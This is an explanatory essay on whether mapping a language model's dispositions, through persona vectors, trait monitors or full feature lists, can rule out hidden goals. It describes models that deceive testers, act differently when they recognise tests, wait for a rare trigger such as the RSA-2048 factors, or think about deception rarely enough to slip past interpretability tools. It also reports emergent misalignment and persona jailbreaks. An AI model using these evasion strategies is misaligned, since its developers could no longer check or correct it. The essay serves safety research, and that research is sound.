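# Can mapping a model's dispositions rule out hidden goals?

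## What it would mean to rule out a hidden goal

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks with software tools. Developers don't write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, so developers have to measure afterwards what the model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it flatters people, takes risks or makes things up. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, adapts the statistics of exam scoring to measure four such tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. A disposition map is a collection of these measurements across many situations.

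AI safety researchers worry that a model might pursue a hidden goal, an aim it acts on but does not show to the people who train and test it. A map of the model's dispositions could miss such a goal. In the best-known version, deceptive alignment, a model understands its training well enough to play along with it and appears well behaved afterwards. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to be able to say that it will not pursue a hidden goal in any situation.

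There are three broad views on whether any evidence could rule out a hidden goal. Some researchers hope that a complete enough map of the model could. The most ambitious version would list everything the model represents internally. Others think it would require understanding how the model searches for plans and chooses among them. A third group expects that no available method will reliably find deceptive systems, and recommends that developers combine several kinds of imperfect evidence and safeguards.

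### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then reworks these lists. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. Researchers call this space activation space.

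A direction in activation space is an arrow, written as a list of numbers for how far to move along each of the 4,000 axes. To find how far an activation lies along the arrow, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the total is high on cheerful text and low on gloomy text, the direction tracks sentiment. Researchers can also add the arrow to the activations while the model runs. If the output then becomes more cheerful, the model uses the direction, and the match with sentiment was not a coincidence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites published cases of this kind for sentiment, truth and refusal.

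A feature is a unit of meaning that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French". Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature is a direction. Zare points out that a disposition may be spread through the network in a way that no single feature or direction captures, so a search that checks one direction at a time could miss it.

### Masked dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the obvious analysis, that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it, and then discusses problems with this analysis. One problem is that a glass packed in protective material stays whole when struck, even though it is still fragile.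 The packing doesn't change the glass and only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition.

Philosophers distinguish masks from finks, which remove a disposition at the moment it is tested. For example, a device could cut the current in a live wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it. An inspector who checks the wire by touching it would correctly find it dead every time, even though it is live the rest of the time.

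Turyn's *On dispositional masks* explains why a record of what happened cannot by itself show whether a disposition is masked. Bubble wrap masks a glass's disposition to break even if nobody ever drops the glass, so one has to know what would happen under other conditions. A glass that has not broken may be fragile but wrapped, or it may be sturdy. Masks can also be partial, as when the wrap lowers the chance of breaking from 100% to 10%.

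The same goes for a model that passes a test. It may lack the tendency, or something about the test may have kept the tendency from showing, such as the absence of any opportunity worth taking or a sign that the situation was staged. Zare lists several possible sources of the same compliant answer, including a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to cues of evaluation, and a deceptive strategy.

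The comparison with glass is imperfect, because packing is outside the glass, whereas a model that holds back when it recognises a test does so through its own internal processes. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue against crediting an agent with a straightforward disposition and then saying that the agent's own permanent, internal dispositions mask it. By that reasoning, the model has a single, more complicated disposition to behave well under test and badly elsewhere. Turyn allows some internal masks, such as drunkenness. The disagreement matters little to a tester, because under either description the model passes the tests and behaves badly later.

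A more important question is how often a tendency must appear to count as a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would display it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This standard works well enough for fragility, but under it a model that acted against its operators in one situation in a billion might have no disposition to do so, even though that situation could be the one that matters.

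### Four claims about a tested model

"The model is safe" can therefore stand for quite different claims. Four of them, in rising order of what they demand, are:

1. A trait is weak on average on the inputs that the testers tried.
2. On a stated distribution of inputs, the model fails at a rate below some number p.
3. No input in a stated set makes the model fail.
4. The model has no hidden goal.

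An average can hide a rare failure. If a model scores 2 out of 100 for deceitfulness on 9,999 answers and 100 on one answer, its average is 2.01. Claim 2 is about rates, so it counts the rare failure, but it allows some failures and holds only for a particular distribution, meaning a mix of inputs such as last month's customer requests. Claim 3 is a worst-case claim, so a single failure within its set makes it false. The set may be small enough to test in full. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, running 10,000 prompts without a failure proves claim 3 for those prompts. But the sets of practical interest are too large to test one prompt at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

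Either of claims 3 and 4 can be true while the other is false, even if the set in claim 3 is very large. A model without any hidden goal can still fail because it misreads a request or because a clever user talks it into something. A model with a hidden goal may not fail on any input in the set, because behaving well on those inputs serves the goal. Suppose the set contains everything that can happen inside a company's test environment, and the goal requires access to the company's live servers. If the model behaves well throughout testing in order to get that access, claim 3 is true and claim 4 is false.

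Whether a map covering every possible input would settle claim 4 depends partly on what a goal is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositionalist view in philosophy of mind, on which a system has desires if its full set of behavioural dispositions matches that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. For a strict dispositionalist, a complete map would settle the claim, since a goal that could not show up in any circumstances would not be a goal. Anyone who thinks of a goal as something the system stores or represents will disagree, because a stored goal can exist without ever affecting behaviour. Even on the dispositionalist view, testers could not settle the claim this way in practice, because they only ever have a sample of the model's dispositions.

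### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Ordinary statistics can support claim 2. Suppose that the model's true failure rate on some distribution is p, and that testers draw n inputs from that distribution independently of one another. The chance that all n come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

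(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact formula for any level of confidence. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 0.10, 299 put it below 0.01, and 2,995 put it below 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many tests. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect's absence from the trial does not mean the drug is free of it.

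If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses, though the true number may be zero. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses would have about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests with no failures.

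Even this limited conclusion depends on two conditions that real test suites often break. *R-BED* states that the trials must be independent and come from the distribution on which the system will operate. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, and the bound for 50 tests is nearly 6%. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 10,000 tests were in Swahili, the bound for Swahili is 3%.

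The distribution requirement is the more serious one here. Suppose that one real use in a thousand is of a kind that never comes up in the tests. The model could fail on every such use, which makes a million failures in a billion uses, and more tests from the same pool would never reveal them. Red-teaming, in which people hunt for failures instead of sampling inputs at random, can find unusual inputs that a random sample misses. But it gives no bound on the failure rate, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) objects that red-teamers may miss serious failures.

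*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) takes up a more realistic case, in which testers find failures as they go. It addresses the remaining probability of a failure of a kind not yet seen. Developers may have no list of kinds in advance, so they can judge during testing whether a failure is new, for instance by counting it as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. A claim about this remaining probability is still a form of claim 2, and the method too assumes independent test inputs.

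### Tests that a model can recognise

A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not a trial is under way, but a model may detect signs that it is being tested, as evaluators have observed in real systems, and adjust its behavior. The inputs that testers did not get to are therefore also the ones on which a model that chooses when to misbehave would do so.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a toy agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agent meets in use. One possible agent passes every test because it takes the safe path wherever guardrails are dense, but it takes a risky short cut elsewhere.

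The preprint also contains a theorem, which assumes that testers observe only a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on signals that go with being tested, and that the possible models include two that act alike on everything tested but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell those two models apart. The proof is short because the last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a developer needs a reason beyond the test results to rule out the badly behaved model. That reason could come from knowing which models training tends to produce or what goes on inside this one.

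A second result in the preprint, which limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in use, is more encouraging. Suppose the two settings are equally likely beforehand, and let I be the amount of information the model's input carries about which one it is in. The probability of any set of actions then differs between the settings by at most √(2I). If tests look exactly like use, I is zero and there is no difference. The bound is hard to exploit because the square root means that a small difference requires a much smaller I. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand this way, testers would have to keep I below half a millionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

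Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, doubts that testers can catch a patient model. His argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) relies on some things being easier to check than to produce. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which it can check by multiplication but the testers cannot supply. Hubinger acknowledges that such a model would have to pass up nearly every opportunity, so the argument concerns a very cautious deceiver. He concludes that plain behavioural tests are trustworthy only if there are independent grounds to believe that the model is not gaming them. He is less worried about tests of capability, because testers can train the model on the task they want to measure, and training should usually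 remove deliberate underperformance.

### Best-case and worst-case transparency

The obvious place to look for those other grounds is inside the model. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) sets out what we would need to be able to see there, and separates two kinds of understanding. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model, such as an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), and working out what it does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether a certain structure exists anywhere in it.

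The difference is between "there exists" and "for all", and it also explains why claims 3 and 4 need different evidence. Claim 3 covers inputs, while claim 4 covers everything inside the model, so a single overlooked mechanism could make claim 4 false. A researcher may understand 95% of a model's parts well and be no closer to establishing claim 4 if the goal sits in the remaining 5%, or in how the well-understood parts work together. Hubinger notes that one way to get from the best case to the worst is to keep understanding pieces until none are left and then check directly, though he does not expect this to be the easiest way.

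His tree has eight levels, which he thinks get progressively harder. Levels 1 to 3 cover three abilities in the best case: understanding the parts of a finished model, understanding how those parts arose in training, and building tools that stay accurate even when developers train a model to score well on them. Levels 4 to 6 cover the same abilities in the worst case, but only for models that are not trying to evade inspection. At level 4, for example, a researcher could determine whether such a model contains an optimisation algorithm anywhere. For deceptive models, level 7 is detecting deception reliably and level 8 is training it away.

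Hubinger gives deceptive models separate levels because they present the tools with a different adversary. Below level 7, the strongest adversary is gradient descent, the training procedure, which makes small local changes that researchers might learn to follow. At level 7, it is the model itself, which may be as clever as its inspectors. The model need not know how its activations encode its thoughts to evade the tools. A simple policy would be enough, such as thinking about deception only rarely, or acting as its developers wish until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering.

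Tools at levels 4 and 5 give correct answers about models that are not deceptive. But a researcher who has only those tools cannot tell whether a model is deceptive, and so cannot tell whether to believe the answers. A clean result from one of these tools therefore has the same limitation as a clean result from a behavioural test.

Hubinger suggests that level 6 might be enough to avoid this problem. If deception requires some simpler ingredient, such as planning far ahead, developers could use their tools to keep that ingredient out of the model from the start, before a deceptive model could arise and evade them. He calls this precursor checking. It works only if deception cannot arise without the ingredient, and he doubts that this is true of planning far ahead, because a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave much like one with a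 long horizon.

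## Persona vectors as a map of character traits

Precursor checking would need tools that can establish that an ingredient of deception exists nowhere in a model. Researchers can already do something more modest, which is to name a character trait, find a direction in activation space that goes with it, and measure how far along that direction the model's activations lie. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this procedure in 2025 and called the directions persona vectors. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), they focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to hallucinate (make up information). The procedure needs only a description of the trait in words, so a developer could repeat it for hundreds of traits and collect the results into a map.

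### From a description to a direction

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to ordinary personality traits and described its steps. A language model uses a description of the trait to write five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The language model also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for checking it. Finally, it writes a rubric that a second model uses to score answers from 0 to 100.

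The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Some answers won't match their prompt, because a model instructed to be evil may refuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which follows the recipe for sycophancy and hallucination, therefore includes a filtering step before computing one vector for each layer of the network. The vector is a difference of averages:

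v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations from answers that show the trait and h⁻ for activations from answers that do not. The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves all the differences between them, which may include more than the trait.

To measure the trait in a new activation h, researchers project it onto the vector, where ‖v‖ is the vector's length:

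s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the average activation was (5, 2) with the trait and (2, −2) without it. Then v is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is 5. An activation of (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/5 = 4.8. An activation of (−4, 3) scores zero, and so does (−40, 30), which is ten times as large. Activity at right angles to v doesn't affect the score, however strong it is.

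Steering means adding a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. Anthropic reports that models steered with the evil vector began to talk about unethical acts, and that the other two vectors produced flattery and invented information. The size of the effect can vary by trait. When Feng and colleagues raised α from 0 to 2, the carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 96.2, but the self-interest score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute the difference to safety training. This is a problem for anyone looking for hidden goals, because self-interest is closer to the target than carelessness is, and a weak response could mean either that the model resists the trait or that the vector measures it badly.

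### Monitoring, fine-tuning and data screening

Chen and colleagues tried three uses on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test the first, monitoring, they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They found that the projection before the answer began predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. The trait was not hidden in this test, because the prompts pushed the model towards or away from it.

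The second use was tracking fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Some training sets had surprising effects. For example, models trained on wrong answers to maths questions also became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. The changes in behaviour correlated strongly with shifts along the matching vectors. Steering against a vector after training reversed the change but somewhat reduced general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better, because the training no longer had to change the model's personality to fit the examples. The vectors therefore account for at least part of the change in behaviour.

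In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of a similar monitor. They built directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At regular checkpoints during training, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict how often the language model would give misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction was above 6%. On 468 checkpoints from three training sets it had not seen, the monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came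 by the time misbehaviour crossed the threshold. A monitor that used only an "evil" persona vector did worse.

These results are good, but the monitor learned to predict the result of a behavioural test. If a model misbehaved only in situations the test did not cover, the test would label it safe, and the monitor would learn to do the same. Nghiem and colleagues propose the monitor as a lightweight way to decide when to run fuller behavioural tests, and warn that it may need recalibrating if the architecture or training method changes.

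The third use was screening training data before anyone trains on it. For a prompt x with the training answer y, Chen and colleagues compared y with the answer y′ that the model would have given on its own:

projection difference = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive value means the example pulls the model towards the trait. They applied this measure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the highest-scoring examples increased the trait more than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed it. Anthropic reports that requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining such vectors with estimates of how each example would change the model's weights improves accuracy.

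A trait direction can pass its own validation and still be unreliable as a measure of something new. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of training models on claims that contradict their beliefs, used eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B to compare two sets of texts that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. The directions had identified their traits perfectly on held-out examples, but only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two sets on every fact. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the prompt used to generate one set told the model to assert the claim and never qualify it. The result may therefore reflect that compliant framing instead of the misalignment that the texts caused.

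### Why a small map might cover a lot

The best argument for trait maps is that bad traits seem to shift together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. If training on one narrow fault changes a model's whole character, developers may not need a separate detector for every fault.

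Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

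To find out what had changed inside the fine-tuned models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of 2.1 million. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activity also separated all the misaligned models in the experiment from the aligned ones.

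The feature sometimes picked up problems that the behavioural test missed. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the test found no misalignment until the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways. These results are evidence that an internal map can reveal more than the tests used to build it. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the case was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could spot it without much sampling, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

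Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. When fine-tuning rewards insecure code, strengthening an existing malicious character is an easy way to produce it, and this strengthens the character's other traits too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) develops this into the hypothesis that persona vectors are gateway features, whose settings determine which later computations in the network become active. Researchers can test this by steering after the layers where those settings take effect, which should fail if the hypothesis is right.

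The fine-tuning data partly fit this picture. Nghiem and colleagues found that a single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in how their seven trait scores changed, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling as power-seeking rose. The seven trait directions overlap, which could account for some of this, but the axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variation after a correction for the overlap. On two of the four models, however, training on harmless maths moved the scores in the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, though by less. Part of the shared change may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning.

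### The assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made a broader map in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then looked for the perpendicular directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The Assistant, the model's usual helpful character, was near the consultants' end.

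They defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the role-played characters. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one such conversation a model ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues put a floor τ under the projection, with v now scaled to length 1:

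h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The formula raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The jailbreaks were prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona to get round its safety training.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that all these findings share an explanation. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why a model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly ask for such code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

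If they are right, a model's dispositions would be easier to map. Dangerous behaviour would come from recognisable motives such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which the model would represent much as it does in human characters. Researchers would know what to look for and have plenty of text in which to find examples. Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be biased towards personas, because representations inherited from the original training text may be easier to interpret than those that form later.

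Persona vectors also don't show whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. The underlying model may merely simulate the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant because doing so serves them. In the second case, an accurate map of the Assistant's character would look pleasant and would not include the hidden goal. More reinforcement learning could make this case likelier. *The persona selection model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists as an open question how anyone would notice if goals emerged outside the persona.

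### What lies off the map

To get from "no mapped trait is active" to "no hidden goal", a developer has to assume that any hidden goal would activate a mapped trait. A little geometry shows how much this assumes. Suppose that the map has 300 independent directions, meaning that no direction is a combination of the others, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Take an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along 4,096 perpendicular axes, and since no axis is special, each contributes 1/4,096 on average. We can choose the axes so that 300 of them span the same part of the space as the map. On average, the map therefore captures

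300 / 4,096 ≈ 0.073

or 7.3% of the arrow's squared length. Random arrows differ little in this respect, and about 95% of them fall between 6.2% and 8.5%. The remaining 92.7% lies at right angles to every trait on the map, like the activation (−40, 30) in the earlier example, and does not affect any score.

Real directions are not random, which helps the map in one respect. Researchers choose traits that matter for behaviour, and emergent misalignment suggests that harmful training often changes a model along such traits. Lu and colleagues found that their persona directions explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations over 18,777 ordinary answers, whereas the same number of random directions would explain at most a tenth. Partial overlap may also be enough for detection. An arrow with 7.3% of its squared length on the map has 27% of its length there. Researchers could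 notice this if the shift were large compared with the usual fluctuations and they knew which combination of scores to watch.

Developers, however, train away the bad traits they can see, so a hidden goal is more likely to survive if it doesn't produce those traits. A model that behaves well to gain access to something has no need to be cruel, sycophantic or careless in the meantime. Its goal could overlap with the map even less than a random direction does. The persona directions also leave between two thirds and four fifths of the variation in activations unexplained. Lu and colleagues think this remainder probably concerns the content and syntax of the answers, which is plausible, but that content could include a plan.

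Even a more complete map could miss a hidden goal, because a projection measures only what is active now. A model that follows the policy Hubinger describes, reconsidering its cooperation only when something very strange happens, could score near zero on ordinary inputs even with a perfect direction for scheming. Probes trained to detect deception and lists of all a model's features have the same problem. The role-playing method may also miss a concealed aim for another reason. Its 275 roles include a spy and a saboteur, but the researchers obtained those directions by openly asking the model to play the part, and a model that conceals an aim from its testers may not be in a similar internal state.

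### The same persona, safe and dangerous

Even traits that are on the map may not determine how a model behaves. On the assistant axis, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. This is a weakness of using only one axis, and adding more could help.

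In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a problem that more axes of the same kind may not fix. They gave models 25 personas built from the Big Five personality traits, either by describing the persona in a system prompt or by steering with trait vectors, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a seemingly benign persona, high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of the requests when induced by a prompt and 81.8% when induced by steering.

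These figures come from a comparison in which Li and colleagues had adjusted the steering strength so that the persona came through equally in harmless conversations, whether the model was prompted or steered. This makes it less likely that steering was simply the stronger treatment. Someone who mapped the model's character from those conversations would have rated the two versions about equally conscientious and agreeable. The persona with low conscientiousness did not show the same reversal, giving unsafe answers 41.4% of the time when prompted and 29.5% when steered.

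Their partial explanation is that, in this model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction that governs refusal, so adding the first weakens refusal. A prompt that asks for conscientiousness leaves refusal largely intact. Consistent with this, two ways of prompting a persona produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), while activations from steering were much less similar to those from prompting, at 0.11 to 0.20.

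The reversal appeared again in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, but not in Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3.5-27B, where steering caused few unsafe answers whatever the persona. Steering is also an artificial intervention, and nobody has shown that ordinary training puts a model into the same state. Still, one counterexample refutes the general rule that a model with a good character profile must be safe. Developers who want to rely on such a profile would need to check the rule for each model.

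### Which claims the evidence reaches

Persona vectors give good evidence for the first of the four claims, that a trait is weak on average across the inputs tried. They can do this with fewer resources than behavioural tests, and sometimes earlier.

For the second claim, about failure rates on a stated distribution, persona vectors can help testers decide which answers or checkpoints to examine, but the bound on that rate still has to come from independent samples with known outcomes. The 468 checkpoints in the fine-tuning study are far from independent because they came from only 36 training runs.

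The floor on the assistant axis bears on the third claim. It guarantees that, for every possible input, the projection at the chosen layers never falls below τ. A guarantee about behaviour would also require proof that the model can't give a harmful answer while the projection is at or above τ. The experiments show that it can, because the model still gave some harmful answers with the floor in place.

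A clean map would establish the fourth claim, that the model has no hidden goal, only if two further premises were true. Every goal in the system would have to belong to a persona, and any persona with a hidden goal would have to activate a mapped trait on the inputs tested. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who have made the fullest case for thinking in terms of personas, regard the first premise as an open question. The second premise fails for any model that can wait until after testing to act on its goal.

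## The proposal to list every feature in a model

A trait map covers only the traits that somebody thought to name. A more ambitious plan, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in the model, including ones nobody suspected, and show that none of them takes part in dangerous behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the case for it towards the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks. Chris Olah, a co-author, returned to it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the aims of his research.

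### From a list of features to a claim about every input

Olah wants to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". This is a worst-case claim, and there are far too many possible inputs to test. But the model is finite, and the same weights produce every answer it gives, so if it would lie on some untested prompt, whatever makes it lie is already in the weights. With a complete list of features, researchers could check every feature and the connections between them for that mechanism, instead of testing every input.

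Similarly, a programmer can check whether a short program can delete files by looking for an instruction in the code that does so, rather than running the program on every possible input. If there is no such instruction, and the program can't call other software to delete files, it won't delete files on any input, including inputs nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues hope that a list of features would give the same protection against "unknown unknowns".

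For deception, the check can't be as simple as looking for a missing concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour too. It could hardly summarise a spy novel or recognise a phishing email otherwise. They therefore suggest a subtler claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out some computation. A deception feature might feed the circuits that summarise stories, for example, but not the ones that decide what the model tells its user. If D is the set of deception features and C is the set of circuits that choose the model's own words and actions, the claim is:

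for every feature f in D and every circuit c in C, f is not part of c.

To establish this, researchers would need to know that D and C are both complete, and they would need an accurate account of how the features connect as well as a full list of them. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it would require solving both superposition (explained below) and the problem of scale. He adds that we may care only about deliberate failures, and that it is unclear how to express "deliberate" in a formal claim.

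Unlike a trait map, an ideal list would also cover dormant goals, because the features and connections a model would use in a very strange situation are in its weights even while inactive. But today's lists come from recordings of activations, so they can leave out whatever was inactive during the recording.

Olah has another reason for working from the bottom up. One layer of an image classifier may have features for dog snouts, fur and eyes but none for a dog's head. A probe trained on that layer will find a "dog head" direction anyway, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a head very well. People who look for a particular concept can therefore find it where the network doesn't use it.

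### Why nobody can read off the list

Neurons in language models rarely correspond one-to-one with features, so researchers usually can't list the features by listing the neurons. A network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition.

A network can store five features in two dimensions, like five arrows on a sheet of paper spaced 72° apart. When one feature is fully active, each of its two neighbours seems to be about 31% active, because cos 72° is about 0.31. The network can filter out these faint signals with a threshold. This works if each feature is active only rarely, since the faint signals then seldom add up to a strong one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and found that the networks kept only the two most important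 features when features were active most of the time, but stored more than two when features were rare.

Because of superposition, the obvious ways of listing a model's features don't work. Going neuron by neuron fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Finding one feature's direction, removing it and looking for the next fails too, because this also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues could train superposition out of their toy networks, but they expect that doing so in a language model would make it perform much worse, because it has to represent so many things that rarely come up. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to leave the model as it is and work out its features afterwards.

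### Segerie's objections

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued that enumerative safety was doomed from the start. His main complaint was that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or just good at recognising guns. This is a sound objection to a plan of looking for a deception feature and hoping not to find one, but Elhage and colleagues had already rejected that plan. In the circuit version, researchers would check what the gun feature feeds into. They would still need a rule for telling dangerous circuits from harmless ones, and Elhage and colleagues offer only the placeholders X, Y and Z.

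Segerie also objected that "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues agree that a satisfactory one is hard to find, and they considered three without committing to any. A loose definition is enough for much useful research, but not for a claim about every feature, because nobody could tell when the list was complete. A defender could drop the requirement that there be one correct list and ask only that the list account for everything the network computes. A list of all the neurons and weights already does that, but we can't make sense of it. The proposal needs a list that is both complete and readable, and it is an open question whether one exists.

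Another objection concerns combinations of features. Segerie pointed out that the properties we worry about, such as hacking skill or situational awareness, are high-level abilities. Situational awareness might combine knowledge of the date, the model's location and what its users need, and a model without this knowledge would be much less useful. The circuit version of the proposal can answer this objection in principle, because a circuit is a combination of features, but a dictionary of 34 million features allows more than 500 trillion pairs alone. Olah hopes that features will turn out to come in families, such as "token X in language Y", so that researchers could study a whole family at once. He also considers leaving the work to AI systems, but he is wary of relying on AI to audit AI. Whether researchers can meet this objection therefore depends on how much work it would take, which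 could be enormous.

The proposal works worst for a system that deceives people even though none of its parts is deceptive. Suppose an office assistant has one circuit that predicts which reports will lead to follow-up questions, and another that picks whatever wording gets the job finished soonest. Neither circuit represents deception, but together they could produce reports that leave out bad news. The assistant would then mislead its users even though no deception feature helps choose its words. We could argue about whether it has a hidden goal, but its developer would certainly want to know that it misleads people.

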